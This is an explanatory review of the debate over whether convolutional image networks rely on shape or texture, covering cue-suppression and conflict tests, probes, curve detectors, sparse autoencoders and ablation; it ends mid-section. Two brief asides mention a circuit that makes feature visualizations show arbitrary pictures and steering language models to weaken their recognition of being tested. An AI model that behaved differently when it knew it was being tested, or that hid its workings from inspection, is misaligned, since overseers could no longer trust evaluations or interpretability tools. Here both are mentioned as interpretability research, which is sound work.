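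On this scale 0 is guessing and 1 is the network's normal performance.

On everyday photographs, weakening shape hurt performance the most. On medical images, the results varied by data set, but removing color generally hurt performance a lot, as one would expect for stained tissue and skin lesions. It made no difference for chest X-rays, which are already gray. On aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture caused large losses, probably because a wheat field or a residential district is a repeating pattern with no characteristic outline.

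The medical and aerial networks had trained only on images from their own field. When Burgert and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet instead, the aerial classifiers relied less on texture and color, with losses up to 20 percent smaller when those cues were removed, and somewhat more on shape. A ResNet-50's reliance on each cue therefore varies with both the task and its earlier training.

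### The opposite result with other operations

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, also weakened one cue at a time and found their CNNs to be mostly texture-dependent. To remove texture, they used edge-enhancing diffusion, which is related to the bilateral filter but stronger. It spreads color along edges but hardly across them, and after 16,384 steps little but flat regions and outlines remained. To remove shape, they scattered 32 random points over the picture, assigned each pixel to its nearest point, and filled each resulting irregular cell with a random piece of the same picture.

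A ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, got 98.9 percent of the originals right. Its accuracy fell to 32.6 percent without texture but only to 84.8 percent without shape. The 32 cells have about the same average area as the squares in a 6 by 6 shuffle, where the basic ResNet-50 had kept 28 percent of its accuracy. The comparison is loose because the networks differ in depth and perhaps in training, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the scrambling method matters a lot.

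Heinert and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared several ways of scrambling on the same 43 models. Average accuracy was 85 percent with irregular cells, 69 percent with an 8 by 8 grid of squares, and 34 percent with diamonds of about the same size as those squares. Turning the grid by 45 degrees therefore halved the models' accuracy, and it seems unlikely that diamonds destroy that much more shape than squares do.

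They report that their measure ranks the models in much the same order as the cue-conflict test, with a rank correlation of 0.905. This is weaker support for the texture hypothesis than it appears, because they adopted the version of their measure that agreed best with the older test. With squares, the two tests mostly disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.268, and with diamonds the correlation was −0.296.

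### Matching the damage

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of unequal severity. How much accuracy a network loses depends both on how much it relies on a cue and on how much information about the category the operation destroys. If shuffling destroys more of that information than smoothing does, a network that relied equally on shape and texture would still lose more accuracy from shuffling.

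The existing checks can't correct for this. Jiang and colleagues moved a picture five pixels to the side, and its shape scores dropped sharply even though its content was the same. These scores compare the two pictures position by position, so they fall whenever anything moves.

Their alternative is the Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI, which estimates how much harder an operation makes it to tell the categories apart. They first describe every picture by wavelet features, which record how strongly the picture varies at different scales and places. A fixed formula computes these features, so no neural network is involved. A standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis, then finds the combinations of features that best separate the 16 categories in the clean pictures. Each picture becomes a point *z* in a space of at most 15 dimensions, and pictures of one category form a cluster.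 The altered pictures go into the same space, where the clusters may have spread out or moved together. Two sums capture this:

*S*(between) = Σₖ *n*ₖ ‖*μ*ₖ − *μ*‖²

*S*(within) = Σₖ Σᵢ ‖*z*ᵢ − *μ*ₖ‖²

Here *n*ₖ is the number of pictures in category *k*, *μ*ₖ is the center of their cluster, *μ* is the center of all the pictures, and the inner sum runs over the pictures in category *k*. The separability *J* is *S*(between) divided by *S*(within), with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Then

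SDI = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(clean).

If smoothing lowers *J* from 4 to 1, the SDI is 0.75. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as separable after smoothing as they were before.

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which moves the points of a grid and stretches the picture smoothly between them. They applied both at many strengths and compared how much accuracy the models kept at strengths where the two had similar SDI values. All five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that, at least under these operations, CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

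The matching may not be what reversed it, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the operations. They report retained accuracy at one representative setting of each, before any matching:

| CNN | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

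Even without matching, four of the five models lost more under blur. At these settings, the new operations were therefore enough to change the conclusion for every model except EfficientNet, which also required matching.

Most of the change is on the shape side. Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur, together with a shape operation that rotates the squares in place, and still found that everyday photographs suffered most from the loss of shape. What differs most is that a ResNet-50 kept 28 percent of its accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle and 72 percent under grid distortion. The older shape measures give no hint of such a gap. Edge similarity was about the same for both operations (0.21 for the shuffle and 0.22 for distortion), and gradient correlation was lower for distortion, at 0.02 against 0.15. The two ResNet-50s may have had different training, which could account for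 some of the gap. The three studies together look like this:

| Study and network | Shape weakened by | Accuracy kept | Texture weakened by | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgert and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 6 by 6 patch shuffle | 28% | Bilateral filter | 80% |
| Jiang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Grid distortion | 72% | Gaussian blur | 64% |
| Heinert and colleagues, ResNet-101 | Irregular cells | 86% | Edge-enhancing diffusion | 33% |

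Jiang and colleagues had good reasons to drop patch shuffle, since it creates seams and mixes pieces of the background into the object. But grid distortion may be too gentle. It bends a dog's ear without detaching it from the head, so neighboring parts mostly stay next to each other. Jiang and colleagues place only blur and distortion on the SDI scale. Separating the effect of matching from the effect of the new operation would require placing patch shuffle on that scale too and comparing it with a blur of equal SDI.

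The index also has weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues reduced the wavelet features to as many as 512 components, then found the combinations that best separate 800 pictures. With so many components and so few pictures, the method can separate the clean clusters partly by accidental patterns in those pictures. Almost any alteration would disturb such patterns, and this would show up in the index as lost information about the category. The features also depend on position, so harmless movement may change the index, much as it changes the older shape measures. If so, the index overstates the damage from grid distortion, and the "matched" blur is actually the harsher operation. But the index could also overstate the damage from blur, which removes many fine-scale features that may carry little information about the category, so the matching error could go in either direction. Jiang and colleagues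 found broadly similar trends with three other measures of category separation, but that doesn't settle whether wavelets are a good proxy for what a network can recognize.

Human accuracy is a more natural measure of how severe each operation is. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, people kept 97 percent of their accuracy under the 3 by 3 shuffle and 98 percent under the bilateral filter, so the two operations were about equally mild for them. The basic ResNet-50 kept nearly equal shares, 83 and 80 percent. The 6 by 6 shuffle brought people down to 76 percent, so some of the network's drop to 28 percent probably reflects a harder picture. This is a crude way to match difficulty, because people scored so close to perfect that small differences wouldn't show. Still, it suggests that neither shape nor texture can safely be ranked above the other.

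### Circles, squares and the case for architecture

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that texture bias is real and that the architecture causes it. A convolutional filter covers a small region, and later pooling steps discard exact positions, so on this view a CNN is poorly suited to registering how distant parts fit together. More data or different training pictures would then only hide the problem.

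To isolate the architecture, Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on artificial pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Each one showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and place. Shape and texture always went together in training, so a network could learn the task from either. There were 5,000 training pictures, and Kayyam repeated each experiment ten times, without the distortions that developers usually add during training. The test pictures came in four kinds:

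- the normal combinations
- swapped combinations, such as a square filled with dots
- texture alone, covering the whole picture
- shape alone, with the texture neutralized

The networks were almost perfect on the normal combinations. On the swapped ones, they followed the texture, so their accuracy, scored by shape, collapsed. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests pointed to the same preference. Kayyam takes this as evidence that the contradiction in the literature comes from flawed images, including those of Burgert and colleagues, whose operations leave behind some of each cue they are meant to remove.

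This design is cleaner than any test with photographs, and it shows that a small network can ignore a perfectly reliable shape cue. It doesn't show that convolution is the reason. Kayyam ran the same tests on a vision transformer and on a plain network with no convolution and no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors, and both also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Something about the task is therefore a more likely cause than convolution.

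The task does seem to favor texture. A circle that just fits inside a square differs from it only at the corners, which make up about a fifth of the square's area and may be only a handful of pixels at this resolution. Stripes and dots differ all over the object. Both cues predict the label perfectly, but texture gives a network many more pixels that distinguish the classes. The texture-only pictures increase this advantage by spreading the texture over the whole frame, and Wolff and Wolff found that a network's preference for texture rises steadily with the area the texture covers. Kayyam sensibly filled the frame to avoid revealing the object's outline, but as a result the texture-only and shape-only scores do not compare equal amounts of each cue. The swapped pictures don't have this last problem because their texture stays inside the object.

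Changing the training while keeping the architecture fixed is a more direct test, and here the evidence goes against Kayyam. Hermann and colleagues had already raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from about 20 to 62 percent by altering the training pictures. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated the development of human eyesight by starting with blurry, low-contrast, colorless pictures and gradually making them normal. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34 percent. A ResNet-50 trained with the strongest version of this schedule reached 90 percent, close to the human range. A milder version reached 70 percent and was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on normal photographs, at 65 percent compared with 63.

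Kayyam responds to results like these by arguing that such training changes a network's behavior but leaves the underlying mechanism intact, so the bias returns when the pictures change. A higher shape-bias score alone could not refute this, because the score can easily rise without better shape recognition. But Lu and colleagues also tested their networks on scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape, such as a village that resembles an animal from a distance. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape 9 percent of the time, one trained on stylized pictures 14 percent, and the strongest version from the new schedule 36 percent. That version still missed most of the shapes, but it beat every other model in their comparison, including much larger vision-language models, and it had not trained on pictures of this kind.

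When Tartaglini and colleagues made the background of the conflict pictures white, a ResNet-50 trained on unlabeled pictures with a method called DINO reached a shape bias of nearly 100 percent, while the one trained on labels reached only slightly above 50 percent. Kayyam also lists contour integration, the joining of separate edge fragments into one outline, among the mechanisms missing from today's models, and suggests networks with feedback loops as one remedy. But the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* reports that networks without feedback could, in principle, integrate contours too.

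Architecture probably still matters. Kayyam built a CNN that keeps only its strongest activations, and it relied less on texture in the circles-and-squares task with no change to the data. The improvement did not carry over to textured versions of two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than CNNs under both blur and distortion, though the two groups also differ in their training. All of these results are consistent with convolution making some cues easier to learn than others, but the results of Lu and colleagues are inconsistent with the claim that no training can fix the bias.

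### What a drop in accuracy can mean

Every suppression test removes information from the picture and also makes it unlike anything the network has seen. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this unfamiliarity can reduce accuracy. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average color. A ResNet-50 trained on normal pictures fell from 76.7 percent accuracy to 0.5 percent, while new ResNet-50s trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.5 percent. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and at least 63 of the 76 lost points came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such pictures.

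Bilateral filtering alters images far less than shuffling does, so unfamiliarity presumably causes a smaller share of the accuracy loss. But retained accuracy doesn't show how large that share is. When a ResNet-50's retained accuracy is 28 percent on shuffled images, the model may need local shape, the seams between squares may confuse it, or the squares may contain too little information for any classifier to recognize the object.

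Once a network has been retrained on shuffled pictures, their unfamiliarity no longer causes errors, but it is now a different network and may have learned to use whatever information the shuffling left. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes this flaw in the method of Hooker and colleagues: the retrained model fits the leftover information, so its accuracy is unexpectedly high. That accuracy reflects the information still in the pictures and is only weak evidence of what the original network relied on. Researchers do need to measure the remaining information for calibration. Training new networks on blurred and on shuffled pictures would show how much usable information each operation leaves, probably better than wavelet features can, though it would take much more computing.

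High retained accuracy is easier to interpret than low. If a network still recognizes most of the pictures after an operation, the remaining cues are enough for it to do so. But the basic ResNet-50 keeping 80 percent of its accuracy under the bilateral filter doesn't show that it can do without texture, because the filter left about half of the texture score. Edge-enhancing diffusion removes more texture, and the ResNet-101 kept only a third of its accuracy under it.

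Even an operation that removed one cue perfectly would miss reliance that is spread over two. A network might recognize a zebra from either its stripes or its outline, whichever is available. Removing only one of them would not lower the network's accuracy, so the test would show no reliance on either. Burgert and colleagues partly addressed this by weakening two cues together. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very poorly with only color. These tests combine the same operations used on single cues, so they have the same problem that some operations are more severe than others.

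Comparisons between networks on the same altered pictures are more reliable than comparisons between cues. A 6 by 6 shuffle destroys the same information for both of the ResNet-50s that Burgert and colleagues tested, so the difference between 28 and 62 percent must come from the networks. That difference may still reflect familiarity with the alteration as well as reliance on the cue. For example, the networks of Lu and colleagues held up against blur almost as well as people did, but they had seen blurred pictures throughout their early training. They were also about twice as accurate as ordinary networks under heavy noise, which is stronger evidence because their training did not include it.

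## What the hidden layers contain

Shape bias and retained accuracy are measured from a network's final labels, while internal evidence comes from the hidden layers between the pixels and the label. Researchers have looked for shape information in these layers by studying single neurons, by training probes on whole layers, and by estimating how many of a layer's units respond to shape. With each method, they found some shape information in networks that mostly follow texture. The strength of this evidence depends on how much shape information researchers would find with the same method in an untrained network.

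### Ten neurons that detect curves

The best-studied neurons in InceptionV1 are ten curve detectors in an early layer called mixed3b. They activate on curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves rather than something that tends to occur with curves, such as clock faces.

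One argument uses feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of a picture step by step to raise a neuron's activation. For these neurons the result is always curves, even when the researchers set the procedure to favor varied pictures. Everything in the final picture is there because it raised the activation, so the method shows that curves cause the response. But *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes a circuit that someone could build into a network to make its visualizations show any picture, such as the Mona Lisa, without changing its ImageNet accuracy. Nobody had tampered with InceptionV1, so its curves are probably genuine, but a visualization is weak evidence by itself.

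The researchers also looked at which ImageNet pictures activate the neurons. The strongest activations came from curves at the expected orientation, but looking at only a few top examples can mislead. Many of the top pictures for one neuron, 3b:379, were clocks. A member of the team therefore sampled pictures from the neuron's whole range of activation and, without seeing the activations, sorted over 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated pictures and curves facing the wrong way. The pictures that strongly activated the neuron reliably contained curves.

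Weak activations were harder to interpret. The neuron activates in about 11 percent of cases, mostly weakly, and the labeler saw no curve in many of the pictures that activated it. When the team weighted pictures by their contribution to the neuron's average activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent. The team attributed part of the remainder to labeling errors, because tracing what had activated the neuron often revealed a faint curve that the labeler had missed. That is plausible, but it counts doubtful cases as evidence that the neuron detects curves, and the test covered one neuron and one labeler.

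Artificial curves avoid the labeling problem. The team drew curves of many orientations and radii, and some raised the activation of 3b:379 to 24 standard deviations above its average. Sharp corners had less effect, and the response grew as the team rounded them. Changing the color or filling in the shape had little effect, as did brightness, color and texture in photographs. This insensitivity is the most relevant result for the shape-texture dispute, because it means that the response follows the contour and not the surface. But barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and the team acknowledged that the detectors are fragile.

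To test the whole family of ten detectors, the researchers rotated a picture. As it turned, one detector's activation faded and the next one's rose, as expected if all ten detect the same thing at different angles.

The other three arguments come from the network's weights. Each curve detector receives input from cruder curve detectors in the layer before, through a 5 by 5 grid of weights. Where the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron activates when short curved pieces line up along that path. Detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. In the next layer, the curve detectors feed into neurons that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, where one would expect curves to be useful.

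If this account of the weights is right, someone should be able to build a curve detector without training it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did so in *Curve Circuits* by setting all the weights by hand. Their neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations, but did not tolerate changes in color and texture as well. The account therefore explains curve detection better than it explains the trained network's tolerance of those changes.

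### From curves to objects

The claim that InceptionV1 has curve detectors has more support than most claims about the inside of a neural network, but it is narrow. A curve with a 60-pixel radius could belong to a cup, a dog's back or the neck of a bottle. Curve detectors would presumably also respond to the bottle necks in the conflict pictures' "bottle texture". They may help with texture too. They respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve, and one of the team's guesses is that this helps the network recognize fur. So InceptionV1 can have curve detectors and still label most conflict pictures by texture.

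Neurons in later layers provide better evidence that the network registers how parts are arranged. Olah and colleagues found a car neuron that responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. They also traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers, in which separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other before a later neuron combines their outputs. Neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have detected dogs from a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, but it learned a more orderly method. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that CNNs detect only texture. However, they come from a few chosen examples and don't show how much the final label depends on these neurons.

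Many other neurons have no single meaning. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the layer after the car neuron, the network spreads its car signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. A neuron-by-neuron search will miss features stored this way.

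Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ,

where *x* is the list of activations at one position, *d*ᵢ is a pattern across neurons, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly that pattern is present, and *b* is a constant. The ten curve neurons leave gaps at some orientations, and Gorton found patterns that fill several of them. A neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into two single-curve patterns, plus a double one that shrank as Gorton made the autoencoder sparser.

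In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) grouped the patterns into small blocks, so that one feature could vary along several dimensions. They concluded that the curve neurons all read from a single continuous structure. On this view, the ten detectors are ten samples of one feature, so their number is a poor measure of how much of the network represents curves.

Sparse autoencoders need checking too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although they explained about 71 percent of the variance. On real activations, versions with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Gorton's curve patterns have better support than an interpretability score would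 provide, because Gorton tested them on the same kind of drawn curves used to test the original neurons.

### Probes on networks that follow texture

A probe can combine all the activations in a layer, so it doesn't depend on finding the right neuron. Hermann and colleagues probed both AlexNet and a ResNet-50 for shape and texture, again using the conflict pictures. Random guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time.

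| | Probe names shape | Probe names texture | Network's own label matches shape | Network's own label matches texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, before pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% | 44.9% |

In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, a probe can recover information that the model's labels don't reflect. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was even easier to decode than texture.

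Shape became harder to decode closer to the output. In AlexNet, this happened across the fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional layers and combine activations from the whole picture. In ResNet-50, it happened at the pooling step, which averages each filter's activations over all positions. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information. The decline may also occur because the later layers give the probe fewer numbers. That can't be the whole explanation for AlexNet, because texture became easier to decode in the same layers.

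The figures for shape are probably somewhat too high. Each probe was trained on about 716 of the 1,200 conflict pictures and tested on the rest. The sizes of the two groups imply that about three quarters of the test pictures had an outline that appeared in training with another texture, but only about one in six had a texture source that appeared in training. A shape probe could therefore have done well partly by recognizing particular cat photographs, for example, rather than cats in general.

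Hermann and colleagues also tried a cruder decoder, which gave a very different result. It classified each conflict picture by the five others with the most similar activations, leaving out any made from the same photographs. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, its classification matched the picture's texture alone 60.5 percent of the time and its shape alone 4.3 percent. Pictures with the same texture evidently produce similar activations overall, while shape accounts for much smaller differences. A trained probe can learn to pick out those differences and ignore the rest, but the network's own labels suggest that its final layer mostly doesn't.

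### What a probe would find anyway

A probe can also succeed because the network hasn't yet lost the picture's information. Early layers keep much of the input, and even random filters preserve some of it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured this in *What shapes feature representations?* with pictures of large letters made of small letters. In an untrained AlexNet with random weights, linear probes on the last convolutional layer identified either letter more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing. In an untrained ResNet-50, the figure was about 25 percent.

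They then trained networks to name only one of the two letters. Training made that letter easier to decode and the other harder to decode than in the untrained network, but probes could still identify the other letter more often than chance. Above-chance decoding of an irrelevant cue can therefore be a remnant of the input that training has partly suppressed. The 77.9 percent for AlexNet is far above chance, but we would need to test an untrained AlexNet on the same conflict pictures to know how much of it training produced.

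How easily a feature could be decoded from the untrained network also hinted at what training would favor. When Hermann and Lampinen made shape and texture equally reliable guides to the label, shape was easier to decode than texture both before and after training. Kayyam's small networks had favored texture in a similar set-up with circles and squares. The favored cue seems to depend heavily on how the experimenter draws the pictures.

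Untrained baselines matter for language models as well. *SAEBench* (2025) reports 94 percent accuracy for probes on a trained language model and 84 percent on one with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders can get similar interpretability scores on trained and random models. Without these baselines, high scores on the trained models would look like evidence of what the models had learned.

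A different worry is that the probe itself learns the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their probes read a language model's activations and predicted each word's part of speech, from a list of 45. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same list and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. They defined

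selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have reached its score on the real task almost entirely by memorizing words. This supports the preference for linear probes, though even the linear one memorized a good deal.

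Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Probes on the model's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it was easier to tell from that layer which word was present. The same caution applies when comparing how well shape can be decoded from different layers of an image network.

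For the conflict pictures, a control task could assign each of the 160 source outlines a random category and keep that category the same for every texture. A probe that did well on this task would be recognizing individual photographs, which is the concern raised by the overlap between training and test pictures.

Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to whatever shortcut seems likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a language model's internal states would lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the model's written reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by averages of 0.284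 and 0.263 for the two models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Sometimes the most informative comparison for a probe is a simple rule. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes to classify regions of a picture as object or background after filling the regions with random textures and colors. The probe on the best model was 98.6 percent accurate, but a baseline that used only area reached 94.4 percent, so most of that accuracy did not require a sophisticated representation of shape.

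### Reading out the outline

A probe may be able to identify the category "cat" from the ears alone. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, used a more demanding test. They froze a network and trained a small read-out module on its activations to predict the object's silhouette. They trained a second module to label every pixel with its category. Each module is scored from 0 to 100 by how much its output overlaps with the correct answer. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50, using read-out modules with three convolutional layers each.

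| ResNet-50 | Silhouette | Category at each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained on stylized pictures | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Trained on this task together with the read-out | 82.2 | 68.1 |

The ImageNet network came close to one trained specifically for the task, although it had not been trained on silhouettes. The read-out scored 58.0 for silhouettes on the random network, so it can achieve that much without any learned features. The category score has a much lower baseline, so it is better evidence of what training added. The results also depend on how powerful the read-out is. With a single-layer read-out, the ImageNet network scored 70.6 for silhouettes, about ten points below the specially trained one.

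A single-layer read-out scored 44.7 for silhouettes on the first of ResNet-50's five stages, lower than the 48.0 it scored on the last stage of an untrained network. This baseline makes the amount of shape information in the early stages less surprising than Islam and colleagues, who reported it, say it is. The silhouette score reached 70.8 by the fourth stage and stayed there in the fifth, while the category score rose from 33.9 to 50.9. Combining all the stages raised the silhouette score to 77.3, so the earlier layers held some information about the outline that the read-out couldn't get from the last one.

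The network trained on stylized pictures mostly labels conflict pictures by shape, but it doesn't necessarily represent the whole outline. In an example from Islam and colleagues, the network correctly labeled a picture "bird", but the read-out recovered only part of the bird's silhouette and gave the category "bird" to only part of its area. Across stylized test pictures, the network scored 60.3 for silhouettes and 26.4 for categories. The ordinary network did much worse, at 45.7 and 8.5, though the unfamiliar style may have hurt it more.

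A failed read-out doesn't prove that the outline is absent, since the information might be in a form that a small module cannot use. But Doshi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They mapped which parts of a picture most affected the decisions of a ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures. The decisions still depended on small patches rich in texture, not on the full extent of the object, so a beak and a piece of wing may be enough for a correct "shape" answer.

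### Counting shape and texture units

Islam and colleagues also estimated how much of a layer is devoted to shape and how much to texture. They took photographs of single objects and repainted each one in the same five textures. If a unit responds to shape, its activations should be correlated across many pairs of images that show the same photograph in different textures. If it responds to texture, they should be correlated across pairs that show different photographs in the same texture.

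Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, spell out how these correlations become a number of units. Average the correlations over all *N* units in the layer to get *ρ*(shape) and *ρ*(texture), and fix a third value, for everything else, at 1. Then

units(shape) = *N* · exp(*ρ*(shape)) / [exp(*ρ*(shape)) + exp(*ρ*(texture)) + exp(1)],

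and likewise for texture. The result looks like a count, but nobody has sorted individual units into groups. It is an average correlation on a different scale.

The last stage of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units. The table gives the published estimates and the average correlations they imply under this formula. The BagNet is the version limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels.

| Network | Shape units | Texture units | Implied shape correlation | Implied texture correlation |
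|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 276 | 841 | −0.22 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 | −0.06 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50, both collections, then ImageNet | 376 | 640 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50, stylized pictures | 536 | 477 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The implied correlations show why "349 shape units" is easy to misread. Even a layer that responded only to texture would get a sizable shape count. The two versions of a photograph in a shape pair always differ in texture, and because there are only five textures, a pure texture unit has a correlation of −0.25 across these pairs. With −0.25 for shape and 1 for texture, the formula assigns 12.5 percent of the units to shape, or about 257 out of 2,048, and the BagNet is barely above that.

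Islam and colleagues assigned exactly 12.5 percent of the units in the first stage of the ordinary ResNet-50 to shape, but that figure is not evidence of shape information. The share rose gradually to 17.0 percent in the last stage. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on choices such as the baseline value, and that the method is better suited to comparing networks.

Those comparisons agree with the networks' behavior. The ordinary ResNet-50 has more texture units than shape units and follows texture in conflict tests, while the one trained on stylized pictures has more shape units and follows shape. AlexNet and VGG-16 show the same reversal. Most of the change in ResNet-50 is in its last stage, where training on stylized pictures raised the share of shape units from 17.0 to 26.2 percent. The first three stages hardly changed.

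The estimated share of shape units fell from 21.7 to 18.0 percent between AlexNet's last convolutional layer and its last hidden layer, while the share of texture units rose from 23.8 to 30.6 percent. Hermann and colleagues had found the same trend in what their probes could decode.

Oliveira and colleagues extended the comparison to 624 ImageNet models, including vision transformers. They divided each model's shape estimate by the sum of its shape and texture estimates, and this ratio had a correlation of 0.66 with shape bias. The internal measure therefore accounts for a little under half of the variation in behavior, and many models' labels favor shape more or less than it would predict. They also report that models with more shape units have fewer texture units, with a correlation of −0.91. Some of that trade-off comes from the formula, because all the shares must add up to 100 percent.

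The counts and the behavioral scores are also not fully independent, because both rely on style transfer. It produced the picture pairs for the counts, the conflict pictures for the shape-bias scores, and the training pictures for the network with the most shape units. That network was trained to ignore textures added by style transfer, so its activations should change less when a photograph's texture is altered this way, whether or not it has learned more about outlines. Islam and colleagues also removed the units most associated with each cue, which tests more directly whether a network uses those units.

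## Changing the hidden layers and watching the output

Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe can detect by changing the activations partway through a run and letting the remaining layers finish. The input and the weights stay the same, so any difference in the output must come from the change. Interpreting the difference is harder, and some well-known results support narrower conclusions than they first seemed to.

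### Three kinds of intervention

Ablation removes part of the activity. A researcher measures the network's accuracy on a set of pictures, forces one unit to output zero, runs the same pictures again and records how far the accuracy falls. The target can also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is a direction of length 1, then

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*

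removes whatever *h* contains along *v* and leaves the rest alone.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Huang and Chang used it to study a counting model. They saved the activations from a picture with two objects, then ran the model on a copy with one object erased. During the second run, they replaced the activations at one position in a single layer with the saved ones and measured the model's final score for "two" minus its score for "one". They repeated this for every layer. Patching the erased object's position changed the answer to "two" only in the early layers. Patching the summary position, from which the model takes its answer, changed the answer only in the last layers, although a probe could already read the count there with about 90 percent accuracy in the middle layers.

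Steering pushes the activations along a direction:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* weakens whatever *v* represents. The researcher measures how the output changes as *α* grows. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did something similar with a network that generates pictures of buildings. Turning up 20 units associated with doors added a door where there had been a window, but not on a tree or in the sky. The effect of steering therefore depended on what the rest of the picture contained. Researchers now steer language models too, for example to weaken a model's recognition that it is being tested.

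### Removing units from image networks

After estimating how many of a ResNet-50's units respond to shape and how many to texture, Islam and colleagues tested the effect of removing those units. They ranked the 2,048 units in the last stage by their association with shape, texture or neither, and set as many as 300 of them to zero. They then measured how well their read-out module could still assign each pixel to its category. The table shows the scores for a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on stylized pictures.

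| Units removed | ImageNet network | Stylized-picture network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| 300 shape units | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| 300 texture units | 37.6 | 27.9 |
| 300 other units | 40.0 | 30.1 |

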